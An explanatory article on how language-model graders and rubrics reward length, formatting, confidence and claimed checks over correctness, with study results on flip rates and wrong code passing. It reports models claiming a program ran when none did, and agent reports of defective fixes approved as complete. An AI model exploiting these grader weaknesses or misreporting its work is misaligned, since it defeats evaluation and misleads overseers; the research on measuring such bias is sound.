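# How graders of language model answers reward presentation over correctness

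## What a grader scores, and where presentation enters

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in free text, and the people who build and compare them need to know how good the answers are. A grader is a person or program that assigns a score or verdict to an answer. A language model used as a grader is called a model grader, or in some research papers an LLM judge or a verifier. Model graders can handle free text and are faster and cheaper than human experts, but Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the need to calibrate them against human graders as one of their weaknesses.

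Some graders judge only whether the result is right. Others judge the reasoning behind it and give a reasoning-quality score. Many combine both into a single score. An answer's presentation consists of the features that can change without affecting its correctness, such as length, layout, tone and commentary. When presentation affects the score, a correct one-line answer can score lower than a wrong two-page answer.

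### Matching, overall scores, comparisons and rubrics

The narrowest kind of grading compares only the final answer with a reference answer known to be correct, which a short program can do. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on mathematics problems. The answers the programs accepted were right more than 99% of the time, but the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers, because fixed rules can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Presentation therefore affects even this kind of grading, though only through how the final answer is written.

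A model grader can also do the matching, and it doesn't have to be a strong model. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a weaker model and a stronger one each compared final answers with the reference, and they gave the same grade to 99.25% of 2,000 sampled answers.

A model grader works from a prompt that usually contains the whole answer, so it reads any headings and reassurances along with the result. *Model Grading*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a typical arrangement in which the prompt holds the question, the answer and a criterion, for example that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The grader reasons in writing and ends with a C for correct or an I for incorrect. An optional setting allows a partial mark, worth 0.5.

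An overall score gives the grader more latitude. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model read each answer and give it a single mark from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. It is impossible to tell from such a mark how much of it depends on the result. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, instead averaged four marks from 1 to 5, for faithfulness (no hidden shortcuts), coherence, utility (each step contributes) and factuality. The marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated at 0.90 or above, so separating them added little information.

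In a comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed the grader each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A consistent grader would reach the same judgment both times. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed its judgment on 25.3% of pairs and the older Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%. Even the best graders they tested were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. The order of two answers doesn't affect which is correct, so at least some of these judgments rested on something other than correctness.

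A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that the grader applies one by one. The score is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total positive weight:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it, 0 if it does not, and a value in between for partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses this form. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so committing a fault lowers the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a formula that gives an answer the weight of each fault it avoids, so an empty answer can score above zero.

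Gunjal and colleagues point out that matching a final answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Their rubrics have between 7 and 20 criteria, with a weight of 1.0 for those labelled essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. They hold that factual correctness must outweigh matters such as stylistic clarity. These weights can ensure that between any two criteria, but two important criteria together outweigh an essential one, so whether correctness counts for more in the total depends largely on what the lesser criteria measure.

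Developers average such scores over many questions to rank models. They also use them as rewards in training. The model writes several answers to a question (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), the grader scores each, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn to produce anything that raises the score, including features of presentation.

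### One problem, two answers

Suppose a question asks for the average speed over a whole round trip in which a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. The trip out takes two hours and the return takes one, so the correct answer is 120 km divided by 3 hours, or 40 km/h. One answer contains only "120 km / 3 h = 40 km/h".

The other answer is long and wrong. It lists the two speeds under a heading and takes their mean to get 45 km/h. This common mistake ignores that the car spends twice as long at the lower speed. The answer then includes a check that the result is plausible because 45 lies between 30 and 60, and ends with an explanation of what an average speed means for the driver.

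An invented ten-point rubric might score the two like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Short answer, 40 km/h | Long answer, 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clear steps | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sanity check | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Interpretation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Layout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The short answer gets half credit for its steps because it does not show where the three hours come from. It leads only on the result, by three points. The other answer leads by four points on the sanity check and interpretation and by two more on steps and layout, so it scores three points higher overall. If the other criteria stayed the same, the result would have to be worth more than six points for the correct answer to score higher.

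All four criteria that favour the long answer are presence-based, meaning that an answer meets them by containing something, true or not. The long answer meets the criterion for clear steps even though its steps are wrong. If that criterion instead read "divides total distance by total time", the short answer would earn both points and the long one neither, and they would tie at five. The sanity check does even less to separate the answers, since 40 also lies between 30 and 60, as does any other speed someone is likely to propose.

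The rubric is invented, but its criteria resemble those in real ones. The physics exam rubric in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) gives marks for identifying the relevant principles and for showing clearly how the final answer follows from the given information. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, also includes a sanity check, but the grader performs it. An answer loses 10% of its score if its result breaks a physical law, such as an efficiency above 1. Under that rule, an answer gains nothing by saying that its result is plausible, though the rule would not have penalized the 45 km/h result either.

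### Which extra text can be evidence

Extra text in an answer falls into four kinds: justification that the task requires, checks that were actually performed, checks that were only claimed, and commentary or layout. These need different treatment because a grader can test only the justification and the performed checks.

Some tasks require justification, which is the working an answer needs to be complete, such as the argument in a proof or the line "2 h + 1 h = 3 h" where an exam asks students to show their method. Justification can be good evidence of correctness if the grader follows the steps. In the car problem, a reader who looks at the averaging step in the long answer can see the mistake. A well-formed argument is much weaker evidence if the grader doesn't check the steps. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models answered 60 graduate economics tasks with and without a distracting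 passage. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, while the explanations stayed as coherent as before.

A performed check is a test of the result whose working appears in the answer, so that someone else can repeat it. For instance, 40 km/h for 3 hours gives 120 km, which is the length of the trip. Such a check supports a result to the extent that a wrong result would have failed it. (The remark that 45 lies between 30 and 60 is also a performed check, only a feeble one.)

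A claimed check is a statement that the result was checked, without the working. A model can write "I have verified this" after a wrong answer as easily as after a right one, and sometimes the claim itself is false. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), two experts confirmed ten answers in which a model said that a program had run and returned a value, when no such run had taken place. The search looked only for certain wordings, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for models that carry out tasks. A model may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

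The line between the two sorts of check is not always clear. The annotation rules in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) count recomputing a step or looking for a counterexample as checking, and exclude remarks like "Let me think again". But they also count sentences that only begin a check, such as a statement that the model will go over the arithmetic, which give a grader nothing to repeat unless the arithmetic follows.

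The rest of a response is commentary and layout, such as headings, restatements of the question, a confident tone, and remarks on what the result means. An author can add any of these to either the 40 km/h or the 45 km/h answer without changing the result, so they cannot show which answer is right, though they may help a reader. But when the question asks for an interpretation, the interpretation is part of the required answer, and the grader should judge whether it is true.

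### The case for rewarding explanation

Graders still have reason to look beyond the final answer, because people who ask questions often need the explanation more than the number. A student wants to learn the method, and an engineer who has to sign off a calculation needs to see where it came from.

A correct final answer may also be a guess or the product of bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning records from three small models and judged the reasoning flawed in 50% to 69% of the cases where the final answer was correct. The figure depends on how strictly one defines "flawed", and longer reasoning has more room for error, but the problem is clearly not rare in models of that size. Pathak and colleagues found two models that tied on final answers, each solving 63.6% of a set of mathematics problems, but differed by 16.5 points out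 of 100 in reasoning quality, measured on the answers in which each model was most confident.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help readers catch mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, showed graders answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, sometimes with the model's explanation and sometimes without. Three model graders, answering at once with no room to reason, judged correctness accurately 55% of the time from the answer alone and 85% with the explanation. The 55% is lower than it would otherwise be because the researchers chose the problems so that quick judgments from the answer alone went wrong on half of them. The same graders reached 85% without any explanation once they had a little space to work the problem themselves. Nineteen students were right 84% of the time without explanations and 81% with them, a difference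 that could easily be chance. Explanations seem to help most when the grader has not worked the problem, or cannot.

### False positives, false negatives and graders that cannot solve the problem

Graders make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers rejected. When reading published figures, it matters whether a percentage is of all answers or only of the wrong or correct ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compared a model grader with human graders on questions about statutes, false positives made up 0.9% of all answers and false negatives 10.8%, but the false positive rate was about 3% and the false negative rate was 15%. Some of the false negatives were consistent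 with the facts but gave less detail than the grader required.

Which error dominates depends largely on the method. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example of each: a strict matching program rejected a correct formula because it had a box around it, while a model grader gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly right. Rubrics can make weak model graders very generous. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority view of three leading models on medical rubrics. With GPT-5 as grader, 4.4% of all verdicts gave credit that the majority refused. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 37.1% did, and only 1.0% withheld credit that the majority gave. The majority view can be wrong, but a gap that large is hard to explain as honest disagreement. By contrast, weak and strong graders agreed almost perfectly when they only had to match a final answer.

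A grader with a reference answer doesn't need to know the subject. Without one, it has to solve the problem itself or find the faulty step. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as graders without reference answers and found that they tend to write out their own solution and compare the answer with it. On hard problems, the grader's solution is often wrong. It contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where a grader rejected a correct answer.

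A grader that can neither solve the problem nor locate the error must rely on indirect signs, such as whether the answer is consistent, looks complete and sounds sure. These signs work fairly well against clumsy answers. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers attribute this difference to weak models making visible slips, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent and well-structured argument. Presentation is only part of the cause, because the strong models' mistakes are also subtler. Still, good presentation is the least reliable sign of correctness in answers from the most capable models.

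Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, so a grader need not always match the model it grades at solving problems. When the three models in *Hard2Verify* (2025) graded the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no statistical correction of its verdicts can cut the number of trustworthy labels needed by more than half. This can happen by default, since in the software that UK AISI documents, a model grades its own answers unless the user names another grader.

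Rubrics can have the same problem, because a criterion can require correctness without stating the correct answer. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists this defect as "ungrounded verification". In the car example, the scores depend on whether the first criterion reads "the result is 40 km/h" or "the result is correct". Under the second wording, a grader that makes the averaging mistake would give the long answer ten points out of ten and the correct answer one.

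## Length and formatting: how their effect on model graders is measured, and how large it is

In the round-trip example, the wrong answer was also the longer one and the only one with a heading. Correctness, length and formatting can also vary together in real collections of answers. Stronger models may write more, and hard questions need more working, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show what the grader rewards. To find out, a researcher has to change an answer's presentation without changing its correctness.

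### The four-version test

The simplest complete design uses four versions of each answer. The researcher writes a correct answer and a wrong answer to the same question, each in a terse form and in an elaborate form that adds no new facts. The grader scores each version without seeing the others, and the researcher averages the scores over many questions. Suppose the averages on a ten-point scale are these (the numbers are invented):

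| | Terse | Elaborate | Gain from elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.8 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | 3.1 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Gain from correctness | 3.7 | 2.3 | |

With this grader, correctness adds 3.7 points to a terse answer and 2.3 to an elaborate one, or 3.0 on average. Elaboration adds 2.1 points on average, 70% as much as correctness.

Elaboration also raises the scores of wrong answers twice as much as those of correct ones, which narrows the gap between them from 3.7 points to 2.3. A test of only correct answers would have found an effect of 1.4 points and missed the larger effect on wrong answers. Part of the difference may come from the scale. A correct terse answer can gain at most 3.2 more points and gets 44% of them, while a wrong terse answer can gain 6.9 and gets 41%. By that measure elaboration helps both about equally, but ranking answers by score still uses the raw points.

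On average, the correct terse answer still scores higher than the wrong elaborate one, 6.8 to 5.9, but individual scores vary. If they are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$. The wrong elaborate answer then scores higher in about 34% of pairs, compared with only about 4% for a wrong answer when both are terse.

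### Flip rates

For graders that give verdicts instead of scores, researchers report a flip rate, the share of verdicts that reverse when only presentation changes.

Published flip rates use different denominators. Suppose a grader picks the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs. A researcher then pads the worse answer in every pair. Of the 80 right verdicts, 20 become wrong, and of the 20 wrong verdicts, 8 become right. The flip rate is 28% of all verdicts, or 25% of the initially right ones. Accuracy falls by only 12 points, because the 8 corrected verdicts offset 8 of the 20 new errors.

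Flips in the unexpected direction help distinguish a preference for padding from instability. An unstable grader will reverse some verdicts whatever the researcher changes, as Feng and colleagues found when they swapped the order of two answers. If accuracy stays the same, instability should produce about as many flips in each direction, so a preference for padding appears as an excess in one direction. The same grader will also have a higher flip rate on pairs of nearly equal answers than on pairs with a clear winner, because a slight preference is enough to reverse a close verdict.

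*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to automate such tests. A program modifies the grader's input according to fixed principles for each of 12 suspected biases. Later studies use the same basic method but add checks that the modification changed only what was intended.

### When the longer answer contains more

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of length is that elaboration may improve an answer. Expanding a 60-word explanation to 180 words often adds an example or a qualification, even if the instructions were to add no facts. A grader that prefers the longer version could then be responding to its content.

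A truncation control helps separate a preference for content from a preference for length. The researcher cuts off part of a full answer, so the full version is certainly more complete and ought to win. A grader that scores only content should prefer the full answer here, but when the extra text is padding, it should show no preference or slightly favour the shorter answer. A grader that scores only length will choose the longer answer in both cases. Since both graders pass the truncation test, passing it doesn't rule out a bias towards length. The control is most useful for graders that seem indifferent to padding, because it shows whether they detect missing content at all.

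In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran both kinds of test on five model graders between April and June 2025. The 50 questions covered mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. A model wrote a short answer to each, averaging 64 words, and an expanded one averaging 178. The 25 truncation pairs compared answers averaging 485 words with versions cut to about 40% of that length. To test formatting, Soumik used 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The graders saw each of these pairs in both orders.

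The preference score is the share of pairs in which the grader picked the longer (or formatted) answer minus the share in which it picked the other, with ties counting for neither:

$$b = P(\text{picks longer}) - P(\text{picks shorter})$$

The score runs from −1 to +1. A score of +0.44 on 50 pairs means that the longer answer won 22 more pairs than the shorter one, for example by 36 to 14 with no ties. A score of +0.76, again with no ties, means that the longer answer won 88% of pairs and lost 12%. The score measures how consistently a grader leans one way, not how many points the feature is worth. If two answers have the same content, even a tiny preference can decide every pair.

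| Grader | Formatting preference | Length preference, basic prompt | Length preference, step-by-step prompt | Complete answer preferred to truncated one, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |

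Formatting had a larger effect than length on every grader except Llama. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the length results can be as large as 0.28 either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama therefore clearly favoured longer answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did, and the results for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no preference. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers amounts to a net six pairs. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored every verdict by which text was longer, but in those pairs the longer text was the original, not the padded version.

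The formatting preference was strongest on factual questions and mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time on both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on mathematics. In creative writing, the preference fell to +0.25 for Gemini and zero for Claude, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. To test this, two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only about half the pairs, while every grader but GPT-4o chose markdown at least 73% of the time. Two readers are too few to settle the size of the gap, but the graders' preference for markdown seems larger than any gain in readability would explain.

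### When presentation outweighs a real difference

Soumik's expansion and formatting pairs were built to be equal in content, so they mostly show how graders break ties. Choosing a worse answer because of its presentation would be a more serious error.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested the effects of length and formatting with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the length test, a model shortened the preferred answer and lengthened the rejected one. For the formatting test, which the benchmark calls "beauty", it removed attractive layout from the preferred answer and added it to the rejected one. Gemini-2.5-Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those where it still agreed with the original human preference.

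Their flip rate counts only verdicts that were right before the rewriting:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{right verdicts that become wrong}}{\text{right verdicts before the change}}$$

This keeps a grader's ordinary mistakes out of the count, since a grader that had already picked the worse answer cannot add to it. The results for eight of the 18 graders were:

| Grader | Flip rate, length | Flip rate, formatting |
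|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% |

Length and formatting each reversed some of every grader's verdicts. Auto-J-13B had the highest flip rate for length of all 18 graders, although its developers trained it specifically to grade. Such training doesn't seem to protect against the effects of presentation, but the benchmark's graders of this type are all small models, so size may explain part of the result. Skywork is a reward model, which outputs a number instead of writing a judgment, and developers often use such models in training. For six of the seven reward models, formatting reversed more verdicts than length did.

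A grader's accuracy on the original pairs poorly predicted how easily it could be swayed. Two of the reward models each picked the better answer in 83% of those pairs, but one reversed 11.4% of its correct choices and the other 23.3%. These rates are averages over the nine features that apply to reward models, which include tone and citations as well as length and layout.

Some of these flips probably come from instability in the graders rather than from the added features. Over all twelve features in the benchmark, Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8% despite a flip rate of 10.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, which is below chance for a choice between two answers, so the added features clearly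 swayed this weaker grader.

The filtering step may also have made the rates too low. It was meant to discard pairs in which the rewriting had changed the quality of the answers, but it would also discard pairs in which the padding influenced Gemini-2.5-Pro's judgement, and Soumik found that this model favours longer answers. Only 291 of the 500 original pairs remained in the length test, the fewest for any feature, and these probably had the clearest differences in quality.

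*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, describes a method called HUB-J. It starts with cases where people and model graders disagree, rather than with a list of suspected biases, and looks for features of the answers that could explain the disagreement. It then takes cases where people and graders agree, rewrites the answers to change one of those features, and records whether the grader's verdict changes. This approach can find preferences that nobody had thought to test and that people demonstrably do not share.

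EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study of 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed an average of 28.6% of verdicts, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to lists, reversing 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test, it reversed 36.6% when the length of an answer changed.

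The last two figures contrast sharply with the near-zero preferences that Soumik found for the same model, but the results do not necessarily conflict. Soumik's score subtracts choices in one direction from choices in the other, whereas a reversal rate counts every change, so a grader with no overall preference for length could still reverse many verdicts. The list rewrites are also harder to interpret, because turning an answer into a *comprehensive* list can easily add points, and a focus on implementation sounds more like a difference in content than in presentation. The 15.4% for professional tone is clearer, because a change of tone need not add anything.

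### Wrong programs that pass

Both studies use people's preferences to decide which answer is better. Code allows a stricter test, because a program either solves the problem or fails. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong solution to each. They changed the code without affecting what it does, and asked model graders whether it was correct. The correct and wrong solutions, each with and without the changes, make up all four cells of the four-version test.

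One alteration replaced the names of variables with random strings of 24 letters. This makes the code longer and, if anything, less informative, because a name like "total_sum" tells a reader what the variable is for. Another inserted functions that the program never uses, copied from solutions to unrelated problems. The results for Gemini-2.0-Flash on Python code show the effect on both kinds of program:

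| Share accepted as correct | Original code | Random 24-letter names | Eight unused functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 79.7% | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Wrong programs | 36.5% | 48.2% | 53.4% |
| Difference, in points | 43 | 36 | 36 |

With eight unused functions, the grader accepted more than half of the wrong programs. Both alterations helped wrong programs more than correct ones, as in the invented example. They also led the grader to accept more correct programs, so it would have appeared to improve on a test that contained only correct programs.

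Random names affected other graders similarly. On Python, the share of wrong programs that GPT-4o accepted rose from 36.9% to 44.6%, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's share rose from 19.3% to 31.0%. Across all graders and languages, the shift was towards acceptance in 80% of cases, and the average change was 4.3 points in either direction. One-letter names made Gemini-2.0-Flash slightly stricter than the original names did, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Asking it to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect on wrong programs from 11.7 points to 7.4, but also lowered its accuracy on unaltered code.

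The evidence on unused functions is less clear. Adding one changed verdicts by an average of 3.1 points, but in no consistent direction. Moon and colleagues suggest that a single unused function may make a grader doubt that the code is coherent, which offsets the benefit of length. In a follow-up on one grader and one language, adding four or more clearly made acceptance more likely. Eight functions made the programs more than five times as long but also made them look more complicated, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and apparent complexity. The random names raise a similar problem, since they look strange as well as long. Still, neither change gave the grader any reason to think that the program worked, so this is the cleanest evidence that irrelevant text can make wrong answers pass.

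### Evidence of a preference for short answers

Soumik, Zhou and Moon all tested graders from 2025 or earlier. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested much newer ones on school essays, and their results appear to show the opposite effect. They had 18 models with downloadable weights score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 on a scale from 1 to 6. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower.

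Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that six GPT and Llama models graded short or underdeveloped essays more generously than people did, and longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors more harshly.

In the study by Rangel and Davalos, model scores still rose with essay length, but less steeply than human scores did. The correlation with length was 0.42 for the typical model and 0.73 for people. The human raters are also a questionable standard, because they may give too much credit for length. Essay length alone, fitted to 100 human scores, predicted the rest better than any of the 18 models did.

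Some of the gap arises because the models tend to avoid the ends of the scale. Essays that people gave a 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people gave a 1 received 2.15. Since the best essays were usually long and the worst usually short, a grader that pulls every score towards the middle will score short essays too high even if length itself has no effect on its scores. The University of Cambridge has reported the same pattern for university essays, with AI systems scoring a strong essay several points too low and a weak one several points too high.

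Rangel and Davalos's correlations allow a more direct estimate. Model scores had a median correlation of 0.53 with human scores. Combined with the two correlations with length, this implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between length and model score among essays that people scored alike, so the typical model barely favored longer essays once the human score was held fixed. But if people reward length too much, a long essay is weaker than a short one with the same human score, and a model that scored the two equally would mildly favor length.

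Translation offers better evidence of a real length penalty. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied four automatic metrics that score a translation without a reference translation. Two were models trained on human ratings, and two used Gemini models as graders. The researchers scored professionally edited translations, which they treated as free of errors, starting with the first segment of each document and adding one segment at a time up to five. Every added segment was also correct, so the scores should have stayed about the same, but they fell for all four metrics. With Gemini-2.5-Pro as the grader, the drop between one segment and five ranged from 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the language. A single minor error lowers the score by 4 points on that scale.

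In this experiment the source text grew along with the translation, so it tests the effect of more material, not of wordiness. A second experiment, run only on the two trained metrics, held the source fixed and compared two translations that bilingual raters judged equally good. The metrics scored the shorter translation higher between 50.4% and 60.4% of the time, depending on the metric and the direction of translation, whereas an unbiased metric would do so half the time. This preference is modest on average, but it generally grew with the difference in length, and the rate exceeded 80% for some languages when the difference was large.

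### What decides the direction

One explanation, suggested by the translation metrics, is that the effect of length depends on whether the grader counts faults or merits. Translation scores usually start at perfect and lose points for each error. If a grader wrongly flags a minor error in one segment out of five, at 4 points per error, a flawless translation has an expected penalty of 0.8 points if it is one segment long and 4 points if it is five. The essay graders that marked down long texts for small slips may have done something similar, because longer essays contain more slips.

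A rubric that mostly checks whether an answer contains certain things favors longer answers instead. Each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion, and a grader that occasionally gives credit by mistake will do so more often for a longer answer. The same model could therefore penalize length when given a list of faults to check for and reward it when given a list of merits. Soumik's results fit this to some extent. GPT-4o had almost no length preference with the basic prompt, but reached +0.28 with a prompt that also required scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Longer answers can more easily look complete and deep. But a prompt that asked only for step-by-step analysis had nearly the same effect, so the criteria can't fully explain the increase.

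A grader's bias also depends on its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the data used to train one of the metrics contained few long translations without errors, so the metric could learn to associate length with mistakes. Retraining it on errors per unit of length, instead of total errors, removed much of the bias. Graders trained on human comparisons could learn to favour length if the people comparing the answers tended to prefer longer ones. Differences in training are the most likely reason that Llama and Claude were biased in different directions when given the same pairs and the same prompt, though no experiment has isolated the effect of training.

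These explanations don't account for the random variable names, which add neither merits nor faults. The grader seems to have treated their unusual appearance as a sign of sophistication, as Moon and colleagues suggest. If so, it prefers a certain look that happens to take up more space.

The direction of the length effect can also change with the task, even when the grading system stays the same. Fronset, a company that benchmarks models, reports in *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* that its graders' chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones in 17 of 22 tasks and longer in the other five. Shorter answers tended to win in advertising copy and translation, and longer ones in summaries and document analysis. Fronset did not hold quality fixed, so the graders may have been right to favor brevity in a newsletter and detail in an analysis. Distinguishing such a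 sensible preference from a bias would require padded and truncated pairs for each task.

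## Displayed reasoning and claims of having checked

Unlike headings and padding, reasoning and checks can sometimes show whether an answer is right, so a grader that ignored them would lose evidence.

### What a check is worth

The value of a check is the chance that a right answer passes it divided by the chance that a wrong answer does. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

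Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $L$, the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. If 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones pass, $L$ is about 1.06, and a pass raises a grader's confidence from 50% to about 51%. If 95% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones pass, $L$ is 9.5, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to about 90%. Right answers pass both checks at the same rate, so testing a check only on right answers doesn't show how much a pass should raise confidence.

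A failed check is also evidence. Failing the lenient check lowers confidence in an answer from 50% to 33%, because wrong answers fail it twice as often as right ones (10% against 5%). Failing the strict check lowers it to about 5%. A lenient check can therefore be worth running to catch the rare gross error, even though passing it is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

In the round-trip example, noting that the result lies between 30 and 60 km/h would rule out an answer of 90 km/h, but it wouldn't distinguish the correct 40 km/h from the mistaken 45. Multiplying the speed by the time would, because at 45 km/h for 3 hours the car would cover 135 km instead of 120. This check works because the 3 hours are calculated from the two legs of the trip, so the averaging mistake doesn't affect them. Taking the mean of 30 and 60 again would just give 45 again.

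The same weakness appears when models check their own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models grade their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from grading as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the two invented cases above, the gain would be about 1 point and 40 points. Self-checking produced the smallest gains. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families. A likely reason is that a model checking its own work tends to repeat the step that went wrong.

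### What a claim of checking is worth

The formula also applies to claims of having checked an answer, with "comes with the claim" in place of "passes". Such a claim is evidence that the answer is right only if right answers come with it more often than wrong ones do, and nothing guarantees that.

A claim that accompanies nearly every answer can't be strong evidence either. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "reconsider" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from the Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Even if every right Qwen3 answer contained such a phrase, seeing one could raise a grader's confidence that the answer is right by a factor of at most 1/0.96, for example from 50% to 52%. These phrases start a check or express doubt rather than state that a check succeeded, but the same limit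 applies to anything that 96% of answers contain.

The phrases would be better evidence of correctness in a collection of answers from different models, since the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were also among the better problem solvers in the study. A grader that rewarded the phrases would be right more often than chance. But its scores would reflect which model probably wrote the answer, and it would give the same credit when that model was wrong.

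*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, and they reported higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. When a correct answer was compared with a fabrication, both picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence between 28% and 36% of the time, whereas it would have been 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. A grader that rewarded confidence on such questions would do worse than one that ignored it. Other kinds of error, such as slips in a calculation, may not follow the same pattern.

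Graders differ widely in how often they accept unsupported claims. *RAILS* (2026) gave nine models reports in which an AI agent stated that it had completed a software fix. In 30 pairs of cases, the reports described the same task and fix in the same words, but the work was sound in one case and defective in the other. The graders had no way to tell the two apart, and none approved the sound work more often. Given only the agent's report, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 96.7% of the defective work, Mistral Large 86.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two smaller Claude models approved none of it, but they also approved no more than half of the legitimate work.

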